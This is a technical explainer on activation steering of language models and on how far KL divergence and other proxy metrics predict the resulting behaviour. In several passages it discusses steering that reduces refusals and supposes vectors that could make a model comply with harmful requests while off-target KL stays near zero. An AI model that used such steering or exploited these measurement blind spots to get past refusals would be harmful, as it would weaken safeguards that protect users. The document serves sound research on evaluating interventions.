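# Proxy Measurements of Activation Steering: What KL Divergence Captures and When It Fails to Predict Behaviour

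## Steering, forced outputs and proxy measurements

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by changing its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, while it runs. Usually a researcher adds one fixed vector to them and leaves the weights unchanged. The goal is to change the model's behaviour, for example to reduce refusals or flattery. Checking for that change takes work because the steered model has to answer many prompts, and then people, a judge model or a rule must score the answers. This has to be repeated for every new vector, layer or strength.

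So researchers often use an easier measurement. They feed one fixed text to the model with and without the vector and compare the two sets of predictions, most often by KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, in nats (the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits). A proxy is an easier measurement used in place of the behavioural outcome, which is the scored text or task result. A proxy can track the outcome well in one setting and fail to track it in another, so it matters what each proxy measures.

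### From logits to text

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\ell_y}}{\sum_z e^{\ell_z}}$$

The result is the next-token distribution. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it.

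To generate text, the model also needs a decoding rule. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) describes the two simplest. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, and sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. The model then predicts the next token from the text with the new token added, so an early choice changes the input to every later prediction.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how the layers between the tokens and the logits share information through the residual stream. At each token position, the stream is a vector, hundreds to tens of thousands of numbers long, that starts as an encoding of the token. Every layer reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the starting vector and all the earlier layers' outputs.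 After the last layer, a linear map (the unembedding) converts the vector into logits. Because each layer adds its output to the stream, a researcher can add a vector too, and the later layers will process it along with the rest.

### Building a steering vector and adding it

The most common recipe is contrastive activation addition, which Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. It starts from two-option questions. One of theirs, about corrigibility (roughly, willingness to accept correction), asks whether the model consents to being changed so that it uses more slang. Option A is yes and option B is no. The researcher makes two copies of the question, one ending in the letter of the wanted answer and the other in the opposite letter, and records the residual stream at that letter in a chosen layer. Subtracting one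 recording from the other cancels whatever the two prompts share. The steering vector is the average of these differences over hundreds of pairs:

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}\right)$$

If the wanted answer were always A, the steering vector would encode the letter "A" as well as the behaviour. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) therefore randomises which letter goes with which answer.

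Other methods use the same pairs but take either the direction along which the differences vary most (their first principal component) or the weights of a classifier trained to tell the two kinds of activation apart. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, prove that, of all single vectors, the average difference minimises the mean squared distance between the shifted negative activations and their positive partners. The proof does not establish what text the shifted model will write.

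A steering vector can also come from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of features, with only a few active at a time. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million features. One feature responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. Each feature has a direction in activation space, so this method needs no contrast pairs, though someone still has to work out what the feature represents.

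*Look Before You Steer* (2026) steers by adding a scaled copy of such a direction. Jørgensen and Hansen instead clamp the feature, fixing its activation at a value $\alpha$, and then restore the part of the activation that the autoencoder failed to rebuild. This adds $(\alpha - z_f)$ times the feature's direction, where $z_f$ is the feature's original activation, so it changes the activation less where the feature was already active, while plain addition makes the same change everywhere.

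With a vector in hand, the intervention is one line:

$$h_{\ell,t} \leftarrow h_{\ell,t} + \alpha v$$

Here $\ell$ is the layer, $t$ the token position and $\alpha$ the steering strength. A negative $\alpha$ steers in the opposite direction. Panickssery and colleagues choose $\ell$ by testing every layer on held-out questions, and they add the vector at every position after the prompt. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* adds it only at the last position. In one example from Panickssery and colleagues, a user proposes eating only dessert. With a sycophancy vector at strength 2, the model calls this a great idea, and at strength −2 it politely objects that desserts are high in sugar and fat.

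Steering strengths from different models are not directly comparable. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) gives the average length of the residual stream at the steered layer as about 1,577 in a Qwen model and about 35 in a Llama model. A steering vector of length 10 is less than 1% of that average in the Qwen model and more than a quarter of it in the Llama model. For this reason, *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) also reports the length of the added vector as a fraction of the typical residual length at that layer.

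### Forced output and free generation

In free generation, the steered and unsteered models each write their own continuation. Given the prompt "The soup was", the unsteered model might write "cold and salty", while a model steered with a vector meant to make text more cheerful might write "wonderful, and we asked for more". The texts differ from the first new token, so from then on the models predict from different inputs, and comparing the texts position by position no longer makes sense.

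For a forced output, the researcher chooses a continuation in advance, such as "cold and salty", and feeds it token by token to both the steered and unsteered models. At each position, the researcher records each model's predicted probabilities, then supplies the fixed token regardless. Suppose steering cuts the probability of "cold" from 20% to 2%, but once "cold" is in place, both models give "and" 30% and "salty" 4%. Averaging over the three positions makes the vector's effect look small, even though the steered model would almost never produce "cold" in free generation.

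Forcing outputs is also known as teacher forcing, after a training method that feeds a network the correct previous token instead of its own guess. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem in evaluating edits to the facts stored in a model's weights. Once the evaluator has forced the token "Massachusetts", a model may well give "Institute of Technology" a high probability whatever the question was. The evaluator then credits the model with a result that is partly due to the forced text.

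One reason to use forced outputs is that a model can process all positions of a known text in a single pass, while free generation takes a pass for each new token. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) feeds text written under steering back to the unsteered model in one pass to compare the two models' internal states on identical tokens.

Forced outputs also have no sampling noise. If steering raises a token's probability from 1% to 2%, a hundred sampled continuations would contain it about once without steering and twice with it, too small a difference to distinguish from chance. Forcing the output gives both probabilities directly. Greedy decoding also removes sampling noise, and *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) relies on it to attribute differences between outputs to the steering strength alone. But two greedy texts still diverge at the first token where the models' top choices differ,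 so keeping the comparison aligned throughout requires a shared text.

In some intermediate tests, a researcher fixes the opening of a response and lets the model continue freely. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) treats these fixed-prefix tests as a separate setting from steering throughout generation, where the text can change from the first token.

### Three families of proxies

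KL divergence is the main proxy that compares whole next-token distributions. On prompts related to the target behaviour, a large KL can look like evidence that the vector is working. Researchers treat off-target KL, the divergence between steered and unsteered predictions on neutral text, as damage. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, average it over a bank of neutral prompts and a 16-token horizon, then tune each vector's strength until the value falls between 0.09 and 0.11 nats. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) uses KL on 50 unrelated prompts as a proxy for collateral damage, and measures efficiency by dividing the gain in the target's probability by this KL. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) also holds KL on neutral sentences constant, but warns that equal KL there need not mean equal disruption of a task. That seems right, since a vector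 can barely change predictions on encyclopedia sentences and still severely impair arithmetic.

Entropy is another such proxy. It measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability, and a steep fall means that a few tokens now hold nearly all of it. Researchers use it as a proxy for confidence or, under strong steering, for degeneration. A related measure is the cross-entropy of steered text under the unsteered model, which is the average negative log probability that the unsteered model assigns to the text's tokens. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) uses it to gauge how natural the text is. The model wrote this text freely under steering, but the scoring pass is a forced output.

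Narrower proxies track one chosen answer. The logit difference is the gap between the raw scores of two candidate answers, such as "A" and "B". Answer probability is the probability the model assigns to the wanted answer. Researchers use both to estimate the model's tendency to show the behaviour. Im and Li, for instance, report the probability of the correct letter on multiple-choice questions and use GPT-4 to judge free text.

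The logit difference determines the ratio of the two answers' probabilities but not their total. Under softmax, the ratio is $e^{\ell_A - \ell_B}$, so a difference of 2 makes A about 7.4 times as probable as B, whether together they have 90% of the probability or 0.001%. In the latter case, the model will almost certainly write something else. Answer probability does reflect this, but it cannot exceed 1, and the same change in logits moves it less as it approaches that limit.

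The remaining proxies come from the geometry of the activations and need no output at all:

- The length (norm) of the added vector stands for the size of the intervention.
- Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors align, from 1 for the same direction through 0 for a right angle to −1 for opposites. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, computes it between each training pair's difference and the final steering vector. High agreement is supposed to mean that the behaviour really corresponds to one direction.
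- Class separation measures how far apart the positive and negative examples lie along the steering vector, relative to their spread. Braun takes good separation as a sign that the model represents the behaviour distinctly.

These are the cheapest proxies of all, since a researcher can compute them before steering anything. They are also the furthest from behaviour.

### Control directions

Almost any large enough vector will change a model's predictions. Researchers therefore apply a random or scrambled vector in the same way, as a control, to find out how much of an effect is specific to the steering vector. The two vectors must match in size. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) matches random vectors to the steering vector by length, while Luo and colleagues match by off-target KL, on the grounds that two vectors of equal length can disturb the model by very different amounts.

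Luo and colleagues use controls of increasing strictness. Their simplest is a random direction drawn evenly from the whole activation space. In thousands of dimensions such a vector is almost perpendicular to any given one: with 4,096 dimensions, the typical cosine is about 1/64. It beats nothing but the idea that any push at all would do. A stricter control draws random directions from within the eight dimensions along which the activations vary most. The strictest goes back to the contrast pairs, flips the sign of each difference at random and averages again:

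$$v_{\text{shuf}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \epsilon_i \left(h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}\right), \qquad \epsilon_i = \pm 1$$

This check keeps the questions, the format and the method of construction, and scrambles only which answer counts as the wanted one. The resulting vector can still, by chance, point in much the same direction as the original. A separate check reverses the steering vector exactly, which should reverse its effect.

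One control direction isn't enough. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) used a single random vector, which moved the measured outcome by several percentage points, and one vector is too few to establish whether that is typical.

### Proxy collapse

Proxy collapse occurs when a proxy can no longer distinguish interventions that change behaviour as intended from those that do not. It can happen in three ways, some of which take more work to detect than others.

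The proxy may stop varying across steering vectors. If twenty vectors all push answer probability to 0.99, that probability can't be used to rank them, however much the model's free text differs from one vector to the next. Liu and colleagues describe the equivalent problem in model editing, where a test that checks only whether the old answer still outranks one alternative gives high scores even when the model's predictions have drifted a long way. Researchers can see this loss of variation in the proxy's values.

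The proxy may also keep varying even when the steering vector no longer changes it more than control directions do. Suppose the steering vector raises the logit difference by 2, and random vectors at the same off-target KL also raise it by 2. The proxy is then measuring general disturbance, which nobody would notice without running the controls.

The proxy's correlation with the behavioural outcome may vanish or reverse, and only scored free generation or task results can reveal that. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) describes a "bump" in the probability of target tokens, where a range of strengths favours them before the distribution collapses onto a few tokens. If KL keeps growing with strength, it correlates positively with success before the peak of the bump and negatively after it, so a study that pools both sides could find no correlation. Geometric proxies can reverse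 too. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) deals with vectors that align with the positive examples but steer the right way only when their sign is flipped.

The collapse of a proxy is different from the collapse of the steered model's text into gibberish. Panickssery and colleagues limited their range of steering strengths because larger ones degraded the text. The two kinds of collapse can coincide. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), a strength of 8 almost always shifts the logit difference, but the completions often become incoherent or go off topic. A proxy can also keep working after the text collapses, as off-target KL does when it rises sharply because the output has become noise. If the text stays fluent but shows no more of the intended behaviour than before, the proxy can collapse on its own.

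## What KL divergence implies about behaviour

Researchers compute KL from probabilities, while a judge looks for behaviour in finished text. If the KL between the steered and unsteered models' whole outputs is small on the prompts where a behaviour matters, that behaviour cannot have become much more or less common on those prompts. A small average KL per token does not guarantee this, and neither does a small KL on neutral text. If the KL between whole outputs is large, the behaviour may have changed completely or not at all.

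### KL for a single prediction

Let $p$ be the unsteered model's next-token distribution after some text $x$, and $q$ the steered model's. The KL divergence between them is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p(y \mid x)\,\ln\frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}$$

Each token contributes the logarithm of the ratio of its unsteered probability to its steered probability, weighted by its unsteered probability. A token that steering makes more likely contributes a negative amount, but the total is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

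This is forward KL. Reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, swaps the two distributions, so it weights each token by its probability under the steered model. The names depend on which model is the reference. Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation*, study student models that learn to imitate a teacher, and their forward KL weights each token by its probability under the teacher. In steering, the reference is the unsteered model.

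The two directions can give very different numbers. Suppose the unsteered model gives a token 1% probability, and steering cuts that to one in a billion and spreads the difference over the other tokens in proportion to their probabilities. Forward KL is then about 0.15 nats and reverse KL about 0.01. Forward KL rises sharply when steering removes a token the unsteered model sometimes produced, and reverse KL when steering adds one it almost never produced. If one distribution gives exactly zero to a token that the other can produce, one direction is infinite. Softmax never gives exactly zero, but this can happen with decoding rules that discard unlikely tokens before sampling.

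### From one prediction to a whole output

Behaviour shows up in whole outputs, so the relevant KL divergence compares the distributions over whole outputs, $P$ for the unsteered model and $Q$ for the steered one. The definition is the same, except that the sum now runs over every text the model could write. There are infinitely many such texts, and Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) conclude in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* that nobody should expect to compute the sum exactly for neural language models.

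The chain rule gives a way round this. A whole output's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and the logarithm of a product is a sum:

$$\ln\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln\frac{p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. Now average both sides over outputs drawn from $P$. The left side becomes $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$. On the right, the term for position $t$ depends only on the first $t$ tokens, so everything after them drops out of the average. With the earlier tokens held fixed, averaging over $y_t$ gives exactly the next-token KL in that context. So

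$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}\sim P}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

The same formula covers outputs of different lengths if the end-of-output marker counts as a token and positions after it contribute zero. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same identity for a steered model, in the reverse direction.

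The subscript $y_{<t}\sim P$ means that the contexts must be sampled from the model that comes first in the divergence, which is the unsteered model for forward KL and the steered model for reverse KL.

### Which divergence a forced output measures

To estimate forward KL, a researcher samples outputs from the unsteered model and runs both models on each output with its tokens forced. They compute $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ over the whole vocabulary at every position, sum these values for each output, and average the sums over the outputs. For reverse KL, the outputs come from the steered model and the value at each position is $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$. The forced pass has to add the steering vector at the same positions as generation would, or $q$ will describe a differently steered model.

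Amini and colleagues prove that this estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors cancel out over many samples. A simpler estimate uses only the log ratios of the sampled tokens. It is also unbiased, but it varies at least as much from sample to sample and can be negative, although the true KL cannot. The better estimate needs no extra passes, because a forced pass already produces the full next-token distributions.

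Other pairings of text and formula are easy to compute but estimate something else. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026) proves that the two matched pairings recover the two whole-output divergences and notes that the crossed pairings generally recover neither.

The measured KL divergence between two models can vary widely with its direction and the text used to measure it. Suppose that on some prompt the unsteered model opens with "Sorry" 99% of the time and "Sure" 1% of the time, while the steered model opens with "Sorry" 10% of the time and "Sure" 90%. After "Sorry", the two models continue identically. After "Sure", the KL divergence between their continuations is 2 nats in either direction. The first token alone contributes 2.22 nats to forward KL and 3.82 to reverse KL. The 2 nats from the continuations are added in proportion to how often the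 forced text opens with "Sure".

| Source of the forced text | Summing $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ | Summing $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered model | 2.24 (forward KL) | 3.84 (neither) |
| Steered model | 4.02 (neither) | 5.62 (reverse KL) |
| Corpus, half opening with "Sure" | 3.22 (neither) | 4.82 (neither) |

The corpus figures measure how much the models' predictions differ on that corpus, but they depend on who wrote it. A different corpus would give different figures for the same vector.

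Greedy text is a less obvious mismatch, because a greedy continuation is one fixed text and not a sample from either model. Temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before sampling, can also cause a mismatch if the researcher samples the text at one temperature and computes KL at another. Changing the temperature can change behaviour substantially. When Piskorz and colleagues sampled from one trained model at four temperatures, its accuracy on science questions stayed high up to 0.7 and fell sharply at 1.0.

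Piskorz and colleagues point out that when outputs differ in length, dividing each output's summed KL by its own length no longer gives a fixed multiple of the whole-output KL. A ten-token refusal with a total of 1 nat counts as 0.1, while a 500-token answer with the same total counts as 0.002. Steering that turns refusals into long answers therefore changes how heavily each output's KL is weighted, as well as changing the behaviour.

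### The one guarantee

Take any behaviour that a judge can recognise from the text. Let $a$ be the probability that the unsteered model's output shows it, and $b$ the probability for the steered model. Drawing an output amounts to two steps: settling whether it shows the behaviour, and then settling which of the matching outputs it is. The chain rule applies to these two steps just as it does to tokens:

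$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \underbrace{a\ln\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}}_{d(a\,\|\,b)} \;+\; \text{KL within the two groups of outputs}$$

The last term is an average of KL divergences, so it can't be negative, and therefore $d(a\,\|\,b) \le \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$. This is a case of the data-processing inequality. Sorting, scoring or summarising outputs can reduce the KL divergence between two distributions but can't increase it.

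Pinsker's inequality then turns $d(a\,\|\,b)$ into a limit on the change itself. Hold $a$ fixed and move a second probability $t$ away from it, towards $b$. The quantity $d(a\,\|\,t)$ starts at zero and changes at the rate $(t-a)/\big(t(1-t)\big)$. Since $t(1-t)$ is never more than 1/4, that rate is at least four times the distance from $a$, and adding it up gives $d(a\,\|\,b) \ge 2(a-b)^2$. Hence

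$$|b-a| \;\le\; \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)}$$

A whole-output KL of 0.005 nats limits the change in how often any behaviour occurs to 5 percentage points. The limit is 10 points at 0.02 nats, 50 points at 0.5 nats and 100 points at 2 nats, which rules nothing out. Tighter inequalities exist for large KL values, but the standard one among them still allows a change of 93 points at 2 nats.

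Within that range, the guarantee covers every behaviour at once, including untested ones. It also covers the average of any score between 0 and 1, such as a judge model's rating. It holds for reverse KL as well, so a researcher who has both can use the smaller. It also applies to averages over many prompts, as long as the KL is averaged over the same prompts.

A small KL guarantees a small change in behaviour only when outputs are sampled. Suppose two answers have probabilities of 50.1% and 49.9%, and steering swaps them. The KL is about 0.000008 nats, and under sampling the frequency of each answer changes by 0.2 percentage points. Under greedy decoding, the model switches from always giving one answer to always giving the other. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply to a study that measures KL on the models' probabilities but scores greedy text, however small the KL.

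When the unsteered rate is known, $d(a\,\|\,b) \le \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$ gives a tighter limit on the steered rate than the square-root formula. For a behaviour with an unsteered rate of 0.1% and a KL of 0.1 nats, the square-root formula limits the steered rate to about 22%. Using $d$ directly lowers the limit to about 10% if the 0.1 nats is forward KL, and to about 3.7% if it is reverse KL. Reverse KL is therefore more useful for a behaviour that should stay rare.

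### A rare behaviour becomes common

Suppose steering raises a behaviour from 0.1% of outputs to 10%, and nothing else changes: among outputs that show the behaviour, and among those that don't, the relative probabilities stay the same. The KL within the two groups is then zero, and only $d$ remains:

$$\text{forward: } 0.001\ln\frac{0.001}{0.1} + 0.999\ln\frac{0.999}{0.9} \approx 0.100$$

$$\text{reverse: } 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.001} + 0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.999} \approx 0.367$$

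The behaviour is now a hundred times as common, up from 0.1% to 10%. If the behaviour is giving instructions for making a weapon, that new rate would be a disaster. Yet forward KL is only 0.100 nats, because it weights the behaviour by its old rate. Nearly all of that value comes from the mild drop in everything else, from 99.9% to 90%. If the behaviour had started at one in a million, forward KL would be almost the same, at 0.105 nats, but reverse KL would rise to 1.06 nats.

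The guarantee holds here, since a forward KL of 0.100 nats allows a change of up to 22 points and the actual change is 9.9 points. If the outputs are 200 tokens long and the KL is reported per token, as it is in many studies, the forward figure becomes 0.0005 nats. Someone who put that figure into the square-root formula would wrongly conclude that no behaviour had changed by more than 1.6 points, when the actual change is about six times as large.

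To save memory, researchers sometimes keep only the $k$ most probable tokens at each position, which can hide the change altogether. Zucchet and Linderman describe either rescaling the kept probabilities to sum to 1 or lumping all the other tokens into one extra category. Suppose the behaviour begins with a token outside the unsteered model's top $k$, and steering raises that token's probability from 0.1% to 10% while reducing all the others in proportion. After rescaling, the steered and unsteered distributions are identical, so the KL is zero. The extra category preserves at least part of the change. The resulting KL cannot exceed the true KL, because lumping tokens together is a form of data processing, which never increases KL.

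### Per-token averages and KL on other prompts

If every output has the same length, multiplying the per-token average by that length gives the total KL. An average of $\varepsilon$ nats over $T$ tokens therefore limits the change in a behaviour's probability to $\sqrt{T\varepsilon/2}$, and this limit loosens as the output grows. At 0.01 nats per token, a 200-token answer totals 2 nats, and the limit reaches 100 percentage points, so it no longer rules anything out. Luo and colleagues tune their vectors to an average of about 0.1 nats, which adds up to 1.6 nats over 16 tokens. Even on their neutral prompts and with correctly matched text, that total would allow a change of up to 89 percentage points in the probability of a behaviour within those tokens.

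Averaging KL over tokens also hides where in the output the change occurs. In *Steering Externalities* (2026), the KL between steered and unsteered models is largest over the first few tokens and then quickly settles, so averaging over more tokens dilutes the early difference. An answer often becomes a refusal or an attempt to help in those first tokens.

Reinforcement learning has a version of this problem, because it often trains a model on text that a slightly older copy wrote. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives guarantees for this case that depend on the largest token-level KL rather than the average, because errors accumulate over the sequence. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that shifts in early tokens contribute more to its error bound, because they affect more of the later text. The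 chain rule weights every position equally, but early shifts matter more when the text comes from the wrong model, because they determine how far later contexts differ from those the new model would have written.

The guarantee compares $P$ and $Q$ for a given prompt. No theorem connects a model's predictions after one prompt to its predictions after another, so a vector could have an off-target KL of exactly zero and still make the model comply with every harmful request it would otherwise refuse. Real vectors probably don't have zero off-target KL, since adding the same vector everywhere tends to change predictions on neutral text as well. Off-target KL may therefore carry some information about behaviour on other prompts, but only experiments can establish how much.

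### A large KL with no change in behaviour

Now suppose a 200-token answer contains ten places where the model picks between two synonyms, say "big" and "large". The unsteered model prefers "big" 90% to 10%, and the steered model prefers "large" by the same margin. The choice affects nothing else in the answer. Each place contributes

$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.1} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.9} \approx 1.76 \text{ nats}$$

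and the ten together about 17.6 nats, the same in both directions. A judge scoring refusals, flattery or factual accuracy would give the same marks before and after.

That is 176 times the forward KL for the vector that made the rare behaviour common. Averaging over the 200 tokens gives 0.088 nats against 0.0005, which leaves the order unchanged. Ranking the two vectors by KL, as a measure of either effect or damage, would put the harmless one far above the other.

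In the formula that splits KL into two parts, all 17.6 nats come from the term for differences within the groups of outputs and none from $d(a\,\|\,b)$. The guarantee doesn't limit the within-group term. A vector meant to reduce flattery may also alter sentence length, punctuation and word choice, and each of these adds to the KL whether or not flattery has decreased. A large KL on the target prompts therefore shows that the model's predictions have changed, but not which behaviour changed.

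KL divergence can be large even when few outputs change. The token whose probability fell from 1% to one in a billion produced a forward KL of 0.15 nats, more than the rare behaviour did, although at most one output in a hundred had to change. Lowering that probability further would raise forward KL but change almost no additional outputs.

### What the number leaves out

KL divergence does not show the direction of a behavioural change. If a model refuses half the time, steering it to refuse 90% of the time and steering it to refuse 10% of the time both give a forward KL of 0.51 nats when nothing else changes. Entesari and colleagues derive that KL grows with the square of the steering strength when that strength is small, so reversing a weak steering vector leaves the KL nearly the same.

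This happens with real vectors too. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) looks for "sharp" directions, those along which the model's behavioural loss curves most strongly as the steering vector changes. It tests four behaviours on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. Sharp directions account for a disproportionate share of the gap between steered and unsteered next-token distributions during generation. Yet in each of the 36 token-level conditions, steering along them reversed the intended behaviour in 53% to 100% of cases. Choosing directions by their contribution to that gap would therefore have favoured the ones that reversed the behaviour.

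KL also does not depend on what tokens mean. For example, in a warning not to mix two cleaning products, the unsteered model might give "not" a probability of 99%. If steering cuts this to 50% and gives the other 50% to a word that turns the warning into a recommendation, forward KL at that position is 0.64 nats, about a third of what a single synonym swap contributes.

Important tokens may also occur in contexts that don't appear in the forced text. If steering changes the model's predictions only after an opening that the unsteered model writes once in a thousand outputs, a sample of 100 unsteered outputs will miss that opening about nine times in ten. The forward KL estimate is still unbiased, but in most such studies it will not reflect the change.

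When a steered model generates freely, its predictions depend on the text it has already written. Entesari and colleagues separate two effects of a steering vector on the whole-output KL. They add a separate vector at each position, just before the final linear map. Each vector directly changes the prediction at its own position and indirectly changes later predictions by changing the text that precedes them. A forced output fixes that text, so the comparison leaves out the indirect effect unless the text came from the steered model. Experiments that compare forced outputs with free generation could show whether the indirect effect matters in practice.

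KL at later positions can mislead even when it is measured on text from the changed model. Forward KL equals the cross-entropy between the two distributions minus the entropy of the first, so it can be small even when both terms are large. Piskorz and colleagues saw this while training a 1-billion-parameter student model on its own output. Early in training, the forward KL between teacher and student became small while the teacher's entropy approached 12 nats, the entropy of a uniform choice among about 163,000 tokens. The student's text had become so incoherent that neither model could predict the next token, which made their distributions similar. A steered model that produces gibberish could show the same low KL later in its output, because the unsteered model, given that gibberish as context, may also be unable to predict the next token.

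## Using KL to set the strength of steering

The same steering strength can be weak in one model and overwhelming in another. A researcher can instead choose a target KL divergence and solve for the strength that produces it. For weak steering, KL grows with the square of the strength, so a short formula is enough. This sets the size of the change in the model's predictions, but how much of that change goes into the intended behaviour depends on the vector.

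### KL under weak steering

Suppose steering changes the logit of each token $y$ by $\delta_y$. Softmax then gives the steered probability

$$q_y = \frac{p_y e^{\delta_y}}{\sum_z p_z e^{\delta_z}}$$

Putting this into the definition of forward KL gives an exact expression:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \ln \sum_y p_y e^{\delta_y} - \sum_y p_y \delta_y$$

When the logit changes are small, the KL divergence is approximately half their variance, with each token weighted by its unsteered probability. This follows from expanding the exponential and the logarithm to second order, because the first-order terms cancel.

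The later layers turn an added vector $\alpha v$ into logit changes of approximately $\alpha Jv$. Here $J$ is the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each logit responds to each coordinate of the activation. So

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2\, v^\top F v, \qquad F = J^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\big)J$$

$F$ is the Fisher information matrix of the next-token distribution with respect to the activation, and $v^\top F v$ is the variance of the logit changes per unit of strength. A vector that only moves the logits of very improbable tokens has a small $v^\top F v$, because the variance weights each token by its probability. Reverse KL has the same leading term, so forward and reverse KL are nearly equal under weak steering and differ more as steering gets stronger.

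Because $F$ depends on the preceding text, the same vector at the same strength produces a different KL at each position. If the researcher adds the vector at many positions, $Jv$ must also include the effects that reach later predictions through attention. The chain rule then gives the total KL as a sum over positions.

### What a KL budget buys

Let $s$ be a behaviour score that varies smoothly with the activation, such as a logit difference or the probability that a sampled answer is a refusal. (The score of greedy text doesn't qualify, since it jumps whenever the top token changes.) If $g$ is the gradient of $s$, weak steering changes the score by about $\alpha\, g^\top v$. A budget of $\varepsilon$ nats allows a strength of $\sqrt{2\varepsilon / v^\top F v}$, so the change it buys is

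$$\Delta s \approx g^\top v\,\sqrt{\frac{2\varepsilon}{v^\top F v}}$$

In a model with two activation coordinates, $F = \mathrm{diag}(4, 1)$ and a score gradient of $(0, 1)$, a KL budget of 0.02 nats allows a strength of 0.1 along the first axis, since $\tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2 \cdot 4 = 0.02$, and the score doesn't change. Along the second axis, the same budget allows a strength of 0.2, since $\tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2 = 0.02$, and the score rises by 0.2.

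| Unit steering vector | Strength at 0.02 nats | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| $(1, 0)$ | 0.100 | 0 |
| $(0, 1)$ | 0.200 | +0.200 |
| $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ | 0.126 | +0.089 |
| $(0, -1)$ | 0.200 | −0.200 |

All four vectors have the same KL. At equal strength, the useless first axis would have four times the KL of the second.

### A closed-form limit on the strength

Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2025), in *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression*, use a KL budget to shorten the reasoning a model writes before its answer. They take 50 questions, each with a long solution by the model itself and a terse one by GPT-4o, and average the differences between the activations at the last token. Their budget is 0.001 nats of forward KL for each next-token prediction. They derive the strength as follows:

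1. The change in the logits has a straight-line part, $\alpha Jv$, and a remainder due to curvature. The straight-line part has length $c\alpha$, where $c$ is the length of $Jv$. If $L$ limits how fast $J$ changes along the path, the remainder has length at most $\tfrac{1}{2}L\alpha^2$.
2. No eigenvalue of $\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$ is ever greater than 1/2. KL is therefore at most a quarter of the squared length of the logit change.
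3. Together these give $\mathrm{KL} \le \tfrac{1}{4}c^2\alpha^2 + \tfrac{1}{4}cL\alpha^3 + \tfrac{1}{16}L^2\alpha^4$.
4. They drop the last term, set the rest equal to the budget and solve the resulting cubic for $\alpha$. Dropping a term makes the answer slightly too large, so they multiply it by $1 - L\alpha/4c$.

The cubic turns out to be unnecessary. The bound in step 3 is a perfect square, $\tfrac{1}{4}(c\alpha + \tfrac{1}{2}L\alpha^2)^2$, so the largest strength it allows comes from a quadratic:

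$$\alpha_{\max} = \frac{\sqrt{c^2 + 4L\sqrt{\varepsilon}} - c}{L}$$

When curvature is negligible, both versions reduce to $2\sqrt{\varepsilon}/c$. The proof assumes a steering vector of length 1, so a researcher using a vector of any other length has to divide the result by that length.

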